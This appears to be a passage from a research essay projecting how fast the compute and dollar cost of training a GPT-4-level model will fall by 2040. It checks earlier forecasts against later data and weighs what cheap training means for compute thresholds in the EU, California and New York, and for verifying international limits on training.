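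DeepSeek-V4-Pro's own score suggests a larger gain. Its training used 9.7×10^24 FLOP, 0.3 OOM less than GPT-4's, and it scores 24 points higher. At 6 to 12 points per OOM, 24 points equal another 2 to 4 OOMs, for a total software gain of 2.3 to 4.3 OOMs. However, part of that gain comes from reasoning training, which may help less in a model small enough to score only 126.

All three cases start from a gain of 2 OOMs. This is cautious, because the true gain in test scores is probably closer to 3. But models trained with the tests in mind may have made progress look faster than it was, and nobody has published a run well below 10^23 FLOP that matches GPT-4. Starting from 3 would barely change the central total, because the central case ends close to the floor anyway.

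### A rate that fades

A gain of 2 OOMs in the 3.8 years since GPT-4's release averages 0.53 OOM a year, so the central case begins at 0.5 OOM (3.2×) a year. A comparison by Epoch AI supports a rate of that size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but did much better on a test of general knowledge, which implies a software gain of 2× to 5× a year. The slow case begins at 0.3 OOM (2×) a year, the bottom of Anson Ho's 80% interval, and the fast case at 1 OOM (10×), Ho's best guess.

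The rate should fade because developers use up opportunities such as better filtering of web text. Automation may not prevent this, since a July 2026 report from Epoch AI argues that the difficulty of dividing up the work could limit automated research. But Patel and Han's *pretraining progress is mostly data* relays Ryan Greenblatt's point that many dataset improvements are easy to test by experiment, work that automated researchers could speed up.

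Suppose the rate starts at r OOMs a year and halves every h years. After t years it is r × 2^(−t/h), and adding it up over T years gives:

OOMs added = r × (h ÷ ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/h))

The period from the end of 2026 to the start of 2040 is 13 years. In the central case, r is 0.5 and h is 5:

0.5 × (5 ÷ 0.693) × (1 − 2^(−13/5)) = 0.5 × 7.21 × 0.835 ≈ 3.0 OOMs

Each halving applies to the number of OOMs a year, so a rate of 10× a year becomes 3.2×, not 5×. By 2040, the central rate falls to 0.08 OOM a year, or 1.2×. Even with unlimited time, the formula adds at most r × h ÷ ln 2, which is 3.6 OOMs in this case.

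Nobody has measured h. The value of five years reflects a judgement that progress will slow noticeably in the early 2030s without stopping, and it has the least evidence of any input.

### Three cases

| | Slow | Central | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software gain by the end of 2026 (OOMs) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Starting rate (OOMs a year) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Time for the rate to halve | 3 years | 5 years | No fading |
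| Further software gain by 2040 (OOMs) | 1.2 | 3.0 | 3.5 to 5.0 |
| Compute floor (OOMs below GPT-4) | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.5 to 7.0 |
| Total software gain (OOMs) | 3.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 to 7.0 |
| Hardware gain since 2023 (OOMs) | 1.35 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Combined gain (OOMs) | 4.6 | 6.9 | 8.0 to 9.5 |
| FLOP needed in 2040 | 1×10^22 | 2×10^20 | 2×10^18 to 6×10^19 |

The hardware row covers the whole period from 2023, so it already includes the 0.4 OOM gained by the end of 2025.

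In the slow case, most of the easy savings are already gone. The rate drops to 0.015 OOMs a year by 2040, so nearly all the remaining fall in cost comes from hardware. The total is still a factor of about 40,000 (4.6 OOMs), and more than 2 of those OOMs have already happened.

The fast case reaches its floor between mid-2030 and the end of 2031. Without a floor, it would give 15 OOMs of software gain by 2040. An even faster start would change only the date it reaches the floor. This holds even for the median guess in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, about 6 OOMs of effective compute in the first year after full automation of AI research.

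The Direct Approach from Epoch AI offers a partial check on the central case. Its default settings imply a typical software rate of about 0.37 OOM a year, with no fading until the gain nears a cap of 5.2 OOMs. Over 17 years, that rate would give 6.2 OOMs, so the cap limits the software gain to 5.2 OOMs, compared with 5.0 in the central case. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because the working estimate of the floor relies partly on the poll behind that cap.

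### Which input matters most

To find out which input moves the answer most, start from the central total of 6.9 OOMs and change one input at a time.

| Input | Low value | Total | High value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floor | 10^22 FLOP | 5.2 | 10^18 FLOP | 6.9 |
| Starting rate | 0.3 OOM a year | 5.7 | 1 OOM a year | 7.2 |
| Gain so far | 1 OOM | 5.9 | 3 OOMs | 7.2 |
| Time for the rate to halve | 3 years | 6.0 | 10 years | 7.2 |
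| Hardware gain | 1.35 OOMs | 6.4 | 2.5 OOMs | 7.5 |

The compute floor affects the total most, but can only lower it. If GPT-4 level needs at least 10^22 FLOP, the total falls by 1.7 OOMs. A floor of 10^18 FLOP leaves the total unchanged, because compute in the central case doesn't fall as low as 10^20 FLOP. The starting rate has the next largest effect, with a spread of 1.5 OOMs.

Three of the high values give the same total of 7.2 OOMs because each raises the software gain to 5.3 OOMs, where it reaches the floor. A much higher total requires changing at least two inputs, because they interact in ways that changing one at a time misses. Lowering the floor to 10^18 FLOP has no effect alone, and raising the starting rate to 1 OOM a year adds only 0.3 OOMs, but together they raise the total to 9.2 OOMs.

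A simulation can estimate how much of the uncertainty would disappear if one input were known, by drawing all the inputs at random many times. Tadepalli applied this method to the question of whether AI research could accelerate itself with a fixed supply of chips. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty, while all the other inputs together would resolve 24%. Most of the remaining 31% presumably comes from interactions between inputs.

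Tadepalli's question is about the frontier, which has no equivalent of the floor because no fixed target limits the gain there. For GPT-4-level training, the most useful new evidence would be a serious public attempt to match GPT-4's score with as little compute as possible. It would improve the estimate of the gain so far, and repeating it every year would show the current rate of gain and how quickly that rate declines. The compute used would also set an upper limit on the floor.

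### From single values to probabilities

A simple method, which can be done in a spreadsheet, assigns probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25% to the low, central and high values of each input. It then calculates the total for every combination of values and multiplies the values' probabilities to get the probability of that combination. Holding the gain so far at 2 OOMs and taking the other four inputs from the table above gives 81 combinations. The median total is 6.4 OOMs, and 80% of the probability lies between 5.1 and 7.8 OOMs.

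The median is half an OOM below the central case because the floor cuts off high totals but never raises low ones. Using the central value for every input therefore gives a slightly optimistic answer.

Smooth distributions are better for a full simulation. The yearly rate can't be negative and could be several times its central value, so a lognormal distribution suits it, meaning that the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. An analyst can set its spread from two judgements:

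spread = ln(90th percentile ÷ median) ÷ 1.28

A median of 0.5 OOM a year and a 90th percentile of 1 give a spread of 0.54 and a 10th percentile of 0.25. Epoch AI uses a lognormal distribution for its cap on software gains, with a central logarithm of 1.65 (e^1.65 ≈ 5.2) and a spread of 0.656. A computer draws each input thousands of times and applies the same formulas.

In their simplest form, both methods treat the inputs as independent, but the inputs affect one another. Effective automation of AI research would raise the starting rate and delay the fading. It might also reveal training methods that need less than 10^20 FLOP, and it could help engineers design better chips. Cheaper hardware also helps improve software. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, which contains the GPT-3 estimate of 170 times fewer FLOP, says that better algorithms probably require growing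 compute, because researchers need it for experiments.

A single measurement error can also affect more than one input. If training aimed at the tests has inflated the estimate of 2 OOMs gained so far, it has also inflated the rate calculated from that estimate. If training GPT-4 actually took 4×10^25 FLOP, both the gain so far and the distance to the floor grow by 0.3 OOM.

A few connections work in the opposite direction. When chips improve slowly, buyers keep them longer and get more computing from each purchase. The formula Epoch AI uses gives a chip a useful life of three years if speeds grow by 30% a year, and twelve years if they stop growing. This fourfold increase would offset as much as 0.6 OOM of a hardware slowdown, before counting electricity and repairs.

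Suppose the four inputs move together, so that all are low, all are central or all are high. The total is then 4.6 OOMs with 25% probability, 6.9 with 50% and 9.8 with 25%. Totals of 8 OOMs or more have a 25% probability in this case, compared with about 8% if the inputs are independent. The true relationship is somewhere between these two cases, so 10 to 20% is a fair estimate for the fast case. A simulation can represent the connection by first drawing a value for how much AI speeds up research, then using it to adjust the rate, the fading and the floor.

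### Errors in other projections

Gains can be multiplied together only if they share a baseline. Magic reports that its efficiency rose 505-fold between late 2024 and September 2026, or about 1.5 OOMs a year. But its baseline was its own earlier model, and the leading open models were already 5.6 to 24 times as efficient as that model. Compared with those open models, the gain is 21- to 90-fold. Multiplying the 505-fold gain by an industry-wide gain up to 2024 would count the same progress twice.

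Mixed baselines are harder to notice when the numbers agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar halving times: 8 months for the compute needed to reach a fixed performance in pretraining, 6 months for Amodei's curve of training cost, which may include hardware, and 7½ months for the price of running open models, adjusted for cheaper chips. A single paper can also contain two baselines. Ho and colleagues found a gain of 6× a year for the most capable models and 9× for the models with the best software, a difference of 2.3 OOMs over 13 years. A yearly rate is suspect if it is quoted without the capability, the reference model and the kind of cost it describes.

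Projections that mistakenly apply a frontier rate to a fixed capability usually take that rate from a study in which the models get larger every year. Gundlach and colleagues found a total gain of only 7.9× at the performance of a Transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, compared with thousands of times at the scale of recent large runs. The larger figure includes gains that appear only in larger runs, so it doesn't apply to a fixed capability. Another sign of this mistake is that a projection is meant to estimate what it will take to reach GPT-4 level, but its rate comes from forecasts of how capable the best models will become.

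Readers can detect a missing floor by dividing 2×10^25 FLOP by the projected software gain and checking whether anyone could train a model with the compute that remains. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses 3× a year for software and 1.3× for hardware, and correctly keeps them separate. These rates are reasonable for its purpose of estimating how much compute inspectors would need to monitor. Over 17 years, they give 10 OOMs, more than the fast case, and the software gain alone reduces the required training compute below even the lowest floor in that case.

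Growth in spending is easy to mistake for efficiency because larger budgets also raise effective compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about 5× a year. If hardware improves by 1.3× to 1.5× a year, the other 3.3× to 3.8× comes mostly from buying more chips and running them for longer. Multiplying the 5× by a software gain of 3× gives 15× a year, or 20 OOMs over 17 years, but much of that comes from larger budgets rather than a falling price. Budgets matter only for a different question, such as when some developer will have enough effective compute for transformative AI, which Epoch AI's Direct Approach estimates. A projection that avoids this error gives the same result when every training budget is held constant.

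## Checking the method against earlier forecasts

Forecasts of software and hardware gains go back to at least 2020, and some can now be checked. The forecasts from 2020 and 2022 underestimated software progress, while the record on hardware is mixed. The two predictions that most directly tested catch-up progress came due in September 2026, but they can't be settled because the index they relied on has changed too much.

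### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated when a developer could afford to train AI powerful enough to transform the economy. She made several guesses at the compute this would take with 2020 methods, based on comparisons such as the computing done by a human brain. She lowered those amounts for each later year to allow for better software, then compared them with how much compute a developer could buy. Her median date was 2050.

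Like a projection for GPT-4-level AI, her model had a software rate, a hardware rate and a limit on software gains. The compute requirement halved every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the starting guess, which is equivalent to a software gain of 1.2× to 1.4× a year. The requirement could fall by at most 2 to 5 orders of magnitude from its 2020 level.

Cotra's main source for the software rate was Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress because researchers can directly optimise for a narrow test but not for a capability that nobody has reached. She also said she had spent less time on this input than on any other major one. She called her numbers "very much in flux" in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post that introduced the work.

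Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) cites John Crox's comparison of the inputs to Cotra's model with later figures from Epoch AI. The model assumed that software would improve by 1.3× a year and effective compute would grow by 3.6× a year, but Epoch's figures were 3× and 10.7×. Software accounts for about three-quarters of the gap in effective compute growth, measured in orders of magnitude. When Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model, the projected date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

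Alexander blames the choice of AlexNet, an easy target for which researchers had already found the simplest savings. AlexNet is therefore a poor guide to progress at the frontier, but it may be a good guide to GPT-4-level AI in the 2030s, when that level will also be an easy target. Software gains were about 1.7× a year for AlexNet and, by Byrnes's rough breakdown, about the same for GPT-2, well below the recent rate at GPT-4's score.

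Cotra's lower caps look too tight. Software progress of 3× a year would reach a 2-OOM cap in just over four years, and the compute needed for GPT-4 level has already fallen by about that much. This doesn't refute her caps, which applied to a far more capable model, but it shows that progress can quickly reach a limit that seemed distant.

Some critics think the software rate wasn't Cotra's main mistake. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues that she got the hard part, estimating how much compute human-level AI needs, seriously wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, recalls changing the values in her spreadsheet to ones he found more believable and getting a median of about 2030. A projection for GPT-4 level has less room for this kind of adjustment because it starts from a real training run, but the compute floor is as open to judgement as Cotra's starting guesses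 were.

### Cotra's hardware forecast

Cotra expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years, which means FLOP per dollar would grow 1.32× a year. This matches the long-run record. Her forecast of the absolute level of FLOP per dollar is harder to judge. In 2020 she predicted 4×10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2025. In 2022 she raised this to 3.8×10^18 because better chips had appeared, large companies paid less than the listed rental price, and utilisation had improved.

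*Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* cites an Epoch AI estimate of 4.2×10^18 FLOP per dollar, which supports the higher forecast. But the figure depends on whether a developer buys or rents its chips and how fully it uses them. An H100 bought for $30,000 and run at peak speed for five years does about 5×10^18 FLOP per dollar. A developer who rented one at the October 2025 price of $1.70 an hour, with the one-third utilisation that Cotra originally assumed, got about 7×10^17, which is less than twice her first forecast and less than a fifth of her second.

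By October 2026, rents had risen to $2.74 an hour, and the same calculation gives 4.3×10^17, below her original trend. Newer chips may have offered better value by then. Even so, her 2020 hardware forecast was roughly accurate for a developer who rents.

### A projection with a scaling error

A LessWrong post from 2020 extended trends in algorithms, budgets and hardware to 2030. For algorithms, it started from the AlexNet result, which would give a gain of about 160-fold over the decade, and settled on a range of 100- to 1,000-fold. The GPT-3 estimate described earlier, 170 times fewer FLOP by early 2024, was already within that range after less than four years.

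The post's budget forecast was more careful. Spending on the largest runs had been growing so fast that the trend implied at least $100 billion for a single run in 2025. The author judged this unsustainable and instead forecast $1 billion to $10 billion by 2030.

Commenters found a mistake in how the post converted compute into ability. One of its charts assumed that training compute grows in proportion to a model's size, but developers who want the best result also train larger models on more text. For a model with 100 times as many parameters, the chart's assumption gives 100 times the compute, while OpenAI's 2020 scaling law gives about 550 times and the later Chinchilla result about 10,000 times. The post's estimates of the compute needed for large models were therefore up to 2 OOMs too low.

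Another commenter thought this objection was partly confused, since a larger model performs better even when trained on the same amount of text. This commenter agreed that the chart was too optimistic, but because its small models had trained on more text than was efficient for their size, which made the benefit of scaling up look larger than it was.

One commenter also objected that training for a task takes much less compute once someone has solved it, and that these savings don't carry over to unsolved problems. In response, the author added a note saying they felt less optimistic about algorithms. That update was in the wrong direction, since even the original range now looks too low. The commenter's argument does help explain why catch-up can be fast.

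### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. About 30 of them answered each question on compute and algorithms. Hadshar compares their median answers with Cotra's in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

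The superforecasters expected 7×10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2024, with a 90% interval extending up to 1.5×10^18. Unlike Cotra, they were forecasting from retail chip prices, so Epoch AI's 2023 figure of 4.2×10^18 is a fairer comparison for them. That figure was already nearly three times the top of their 2024 interval. Hadshar quotes one team admitting that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. Many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia table, so they predicted worse prices for the future than chips had already achieved.

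They also expected compute prices to halve every 4.1 years, which means performance per dollar would grow by 1.18× a year, with a range of 1.10× to 1.31×. It has grown by 1.49× a year since 2023, but their forecast runs to 2050, and a slowdown could still bring the growth rate closer to what they expected.

The forecasters' median estimate for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, with an upper bound of $70 million. At the earlier price of 4.7×10^17 FLOP per dollar, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released that year, would have cost about $80 million to train.

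On software, the tournament asked forecasters how far the compute needed to match AlexNet would fall. The median answer implied a halving every 1.6 years, or a gain of 1.5× a year, compared with the 2.5× that Epoch AI measured for image classifiers. This question may never have a good answer. Forecasters noticed that OpenAI had invited researchers to submit more efficient models to a public leaderboard, but nobody had submitted one. Forecasts of the compute needed to reach GPT-4 level could run into the same problem.

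Hadshar put the superforecasters' median inputs into Cotra's model, which moved its median date from 2050 to about 2090. Slower growth in spending was the largest cause, followed by a slower fall in compute prices.

### Aschenbrenner's count of OOMs

In *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that compute and algorithms would each add about 0.5 OOM a year after GPT-4. He expected 1 to 3 OOMs of algorithmic gain by the end of 2027, with a best guess of 2. He reasoned that gains would get harder to find, but that AI companies would keep the trend going by spending much more on research.

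His forecast for compute has held up well. The compute used in the largest runs has grown 3.6× to 5× a year (0.56 to 0.70 OOM), depending on the source.

The software forecast is harder to check because he counted only improvements to the base model. He put reasoning, tool use and most other post-training gains in a separate category called "unhobbling". The 150-fold fall in compute at GPT-4's test score includes those gains, so it can't confirm his number. Magic's training run is a better comparison because it produced a strong base model with 2.1 OOMs less compute than GPT-4. That suggests catch-up progress reached his best guess more than a year early, but he was forecasting progress at the frontier, which could be slower.

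Aschenbrenner had better data than Cotra. By 2024, Epoch AI had estimated software gains of about 0.5 OOM a year for both image and language models, and he extended that rate by less than four years. His success so far shows that the trend continued for a few years, but it doesn't show that anyone can predict when it will end.

### A prediction for September 2026

Scher and Shah, who disagreed over the 60× estimate, both made predictions that others could check. They started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index and took an estimated 3.8×10^24 FLOP to train. Each predicted the least compute that would be needed a year later to train a model scoring 65.

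| | Central prediction | 80% interval | Fall in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9×10^23 FLOP | 1.9×10^22 to 1.9×10^24 | 20× (2× to 200×) |
| Shah | 3×10^23 FLOP | 6×10^22 to 10^24 | 13× (4× to 63×) |

The index then changed several times. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis made it harder, and according to VentureBeat, the top models' scores dropped from 73 to 50 or below. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to tasks that take models many steps. On 6 August, the leading model on the index, Claude Opus 5, scored 63, still below 65. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* lists two more versions of the index in early September, just before the deadline.

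A literal reading is useless because a score of 65, once within reach of a fairly cheap open model, had moved beyond the best model in the world. Raschka warns in *AA Intelligence Index* that scores from different versions can reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

The ECI could replace the original index, but its ranking doesn't include the training compute needed to check the forecast. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scores 144 on the ECI. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* ranks it 100th of 242 models, compared with 10th of 142 at its release, so about 90 more models now score higher. Any of them could be the low-compute model that Scher and Shah predicted.

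Magic's training run is the closest substitute. It used 1.58×10^23 FLOP, slightly less than both central predictions and inside both intervals. But Magic's model has no score on either index, and its weak results on competition math leave its overall ability in doubt. The predictions therefore remain unresolved, with weak evidence in their favour.

A proper check would score DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and the cheapest models of September 2026 on the same tests. The Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis launched in October, should make this easier because its scores can stay comparable when the tests change. It uses item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

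Even a clear result would be weak evidence of whether the intervals were the right width. A forecaster's 80% intervals are too narrow if they contain the answer only half the time, but any one of them would still have an even chance of containing it.

### How far the record reaches

The software forecasts rise steeply over time:

| Forecast | What it covered | Software gain per year | OOMs per year |
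|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Training transformative AI | 1.2–1.4× | 0.09–0.15 |
| LessWrong post, 2020 | Machine learning in general, to 2030 | 1.6–2.0× | 0.20–0.30 |
| Tournament, 2022 | Matching AlexNet, 2024–2030 | 1.5× | 0.19 |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Base language models, to 2027 | 3.2× | 0.50 |
| Shah, 2025 | Cheapest model at a fixed score, one year | 13× | 1.1 |
| Scher, 2025 | Cheapest model at a fixed score, one year | 20× | 1.3 |

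The first three underestimates all drew on Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet result, so they are closer to one repeated mistake than to evidence that forecasters always underestimate software progress. The newest and highest rates could also share an error, because they draw on Epoch AI's compute estimates.

Stated ranges were often too narrow. Alexander notes that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as those forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had pointed out one cause in 2022. The model used single fixed values for the software and hardware rates, when it should have used distributions that change over time.

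Rates can also change suddenly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that growth in the best ECI scores sped up by 90% in 2024. A straight line fitted to the previous two years would not have predicted this.

An error as large as Cotra's, the difference between gains of 1.3× and 3× a year, compounds to 6.2 OOMs over 17 years if nothing limits the gain. With a floor 5.3 OOMs below GPT-4's compute, the difference is 3.4 OOMs, because only the faster rate reaches the floor.

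Like Cotra's forecast, the central case for 2040 slows a measured rate on the basis of judgement. The adjustment matters less here because the floor limits the gain anyway, but that holds only if the floor is about right. If the true floor were 10^18 FLOP and progress didn't fade, the software gain would be 7.3 OOMs instead of 5.0.

None of these forecasts is more than about six years old, and 2040 is another 13 years away. They offer some support for a rate near 3× a year until the late 2020s, but they don't show how quickly progress will slow in the 2030s or where the floor is.

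## What the gains would mean for GPT-4-level models and GPT-4-sized runs

In the central case for 2040, the compute to train a GPT-4-level model costs a few dollars. A run as large as GPT-4's costs about $350,000 and produces a far more capable model. Few people may train a GPT-4-level model even when the compute costs a few dollars, because other costs fall more slowly and better models are already free to download. But the fall in cost weakens laws and treaties that use FLOP to decide which models need attention.

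### The price of GPT-4-level training

At 40% utilisation, or about 4×10^14 useful operations a second per chip, GPT-4's training run would take about 14 million H100-hours. At $2 an hour, a round figure between the October 2025 price of $1.70 and the October 2026 price of $2.74, that would cost $28 million. OpenAI probably paid much more, since Pilz and colleagues cite a report that the run cost up to $100 million. It used older A100s, and $100 million for 57 million A100-hours is $1.75 an hour.

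Each OOM of software gain divides the price by ten. Before any hardware gain, three OOMs reduce $28 million to $28,000, and five reduce it to $280. The table applies this calculation to the three cases for 2040. The column for 2040 hardware assumes a 2023 price of $2 an hour and applies each case's hardware gain.

| | FLOP needed | H100-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost with 2040 hardware | Who could pay for the compute |
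|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 2×10^25 | 14 million | $28 million | – | Large companies |
| End of 2026 | 2×10^23 | 140,000 | $280,000 | – | Small companies, some university groups |
| Slow case, 2040 | 1.3×10^22 | 8,800 | $18,000 | $800 | Hobbyists |
| Central case, 2040 | 2×10^20 | 140 | $280 | $3.50 | Almost anyone |
| Fast case, 2040 | 2×10^18 to 6×10^19 | 1.4 to 44 | $3 to $90 | 1 to 28 cents | Almost anyone |

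The amounts below a few dollars shouldn't be taken literally, because preparing the data and setting up the machine would cost more than that. The differences between the cases no longer matter for access, since even the slow case brings the compute within an individual's budget.

People could also train a GPT-4-level model at home. An H100 costs about $30,000. With the central hardware gain of 1.9 OOMs, a chip of the same speed would cost about $380 in 2040 and could train the model in six days. In the slow case, the chip would cost about $1,300 and need a year. Both prices assume that chip prices fall as fast for households as for data centres.

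### Costs that fall more slowly

Compute is only part of the cost of making a model. Suppose everything else costs $10,000 in 2040. The total would be about $10,800 in the slow case and $10,004 in the central case, so a 200-fold difference in the cost of compute would change the total by only 8%. In either case, the total would be about 3.4 OOMs below $28 million, while the cost of compute alone would fall by 6.9 OOMs in the central case.

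Staff are the most obvious example. An engineer's time doesn't get cheaper when chips do, and a week of it would cost far more than the compute in the central case. AI agents may take over most of this work, which would lower its price too. But the developer also has to know the best methods. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 and almost nothing comparable for GPT-4. They expect unpublished advances to spread mainly through leaks, parallel discoveries and employees who change jobs. A newcomer without access to these advances would get a smaller software gain.

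Good public datasets are free, but material from paid experts is expensive, and its price depends on wages. If one company controlled a large share of the best data, cheap compute wouldn't help its rivals much.

Failed runs are a smaller problem. A developer who needs 20 attempts pays for all 20, but each attempt gets cheaper along with the final run, so the remaining burden is mostly the time people spend working out what went wrong. Broken hardware adds very little. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that chip failures every three hours during Llama 3's training reduced utilisation by only about 1%.

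Generating training text with a stronger teacher model could take more compute than training the student on it. At two operations per parameter for each token, a teacher that uses 25 billion parameters at a time needs about 5×10^20 FLOP to write 10 billion tokens. Training a billion-parameter student on those tokens takes 6×10^19 FLOP, about an eighth as much. Today, generating the text usually takes less compute than training. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic text for Microsoft's phi-4, which relied on such text unusually heavily, took about 25% as much compute as pretraining. If a developer publishes the text, others don't have to generate it themselves, but the owners of the best teachers may refuse to let others train on their output.

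### Downloading a model instead

Most people who want a GPT-4-level model have no reason to train one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which anyone can download, scores 24 points above GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). People who download a model don't need training data or engineers to build it, and they pay only to run it. Small models are also cheap to run. A 1.2-billion-parameter model, the size of LG's EXAONE, takes up about 2.4 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so it fits on a phone.

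Releases also spread capabilities much faster than falling costs do. At recent rates, a hundredfold fall in the cost of training takes years, whereas a developer can publish a model's parameters in an afternoon. Pilz and colleagues stress that nobody can reverse a release. Once the parameters are public, the developer can't charge for the model or enforce rules about its use. The developer keeps that control when users can reach the model only through the developer's servers. Theft of the parameters would have much the same effect as a release.

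Cheap training still matters to people who don't trust a downloaded model or who want to control exactly what their model is trained on. It matters most for capabilities that developers keep to themselves. If every company withheld its models above some level, falling training costs would determine how long it took others to reach that level. This no longer applies to GPT-4-level models, which can already be downloaded.

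### What happens to compute thresholds

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* still lists this threshold in the text as of 27 July 2026.

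California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the National Law Review, its most demanding duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, now has nearly the same definitions. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the 10^26 threshold.

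| | 10^25 FLOP (EU) | 10^26 FLOP (California, New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of a run at the threshold, $2 an hour | $14 million | $139 million |
| Same run with 2040 hardware, central case | $175,000 | $1.75 million |
| GPT-4's original run | Twice the threshold | A fifth of it |
| GPT-4-level run at the end of 2026 | 1/50 | 1/500 |
| GPT-4-level run in 2040, central case | 1/50,000 | 1/500,000 |

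GPT-4 itself would be above the EU's threshold, but a 2× software gain was enough to bring an equally capable model down to it. At 3.2× a year, that gain takes about seven months, so a fixed threshold stops covering models with a given capability quite quickly.

The same threshold also applies to more developers over time, because hardware gains make large runs affordable. By 2040, a small company could exceed the EU's threshold for the price of a few cars. Epoch AI has already identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP. For 10^26, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue test in California and New York would spare most small developers the heaviest duties, but Article 51 has no such test.

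### The arguments over where to set them

The case for lowering thresholds is that a dangerous capability is just as dangerous when it takes less compute. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

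Lowering the threshold fast enough to keep covering GPT-4-level models would soon make it unworkable. In the central case, it would have to fall to 2×10^20 FLOP by 2040, only about five times what nanochat used to match GPT-2. A machine with eight H100s could do that much computation in 17 hours. Regulators would have to monitor universities, small companies and hobbyists, most of them training harmless models, and deal with thousands of old models that used that much compute inefficiently.

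In a study for the Commission's research service, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 instead. They think compute is most useful for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, about as many as regulators can examine properly. Their forecasts for the number of models above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000. They also suggest keeping the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known run, so that it rises with the frontier. They would lower it only as a last resort, if other forms of oversight failed.

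Regulators who watch the largest training runs are relying on large developers to reach new capabilities first, as Pilz and colleagues expect. Better methods and cheaper chips let small developers reach existing capabilities (the access effect), but they also let large developers reach new ones (the performance effect). These regulators should therefore see most of the dangerous capabilities before they spread.

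The amount of warning depends on the gap between budgets. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget is 2 OOMs behind. If software improves by 3.2× a year and hardware by 1.3×, they together gain 0.6 OOM a year, and the smaller developer can match the leader's current model in a little over three years. With software at 10× a year and hardware at 1.49×, it takes less than two years. Secrecy about methods would lengthen the delay, and a public release would end it immediately.

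Some dangerous capabilities may never need a large training run. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, and that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. A compute threshold set at the frontier would miss such tools, as would any lower threshold that is still high enough to enforce.

Another objection is that FLOP no longer track capability well even at the frontier. In an essay written with members of Google DeepMind, Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model probably built on it. Reasoning training, combined with longer thinking before each answer, raised the score on a graduate-level science test from 48% to 77%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. A simple total of training FLOP counts this compute the same as any other. It also omits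 the compute for reward models, which judge answers during reinforcement learning, and usually the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher.

New York's original RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model, but the amended version dropped that clause. It also dropped the condition that a covered model cost more than $100 million to train. This second change made the law more durable, because a modest fall in chip prices would have brought a 10^26-FLOP run below that threshold.

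Epoch AI and its co-authors would keep compute as one measure among several, and add capability tests and rules for particular uses or organisations. The AI Act already lets the Commission designate a model based on its capabilities, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. This combination seems better than lowering the threshold or abandoning it. Compute is useful for deciding which models to test first, since a developer knows the approximate total before training starts. But a compute threshold can't keep a capability rare, and GPT-4-level capabilities are already widespread.

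### Verifying limits on training

Countries that agree to limit training need a way to check on each other. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart suggest that inspectors first locate the AI chips, then rule out sites too small for a prohibited run. Each remaining site would keep records of what its chips did and show inspectors that the unexplained hours were too few for a violation.

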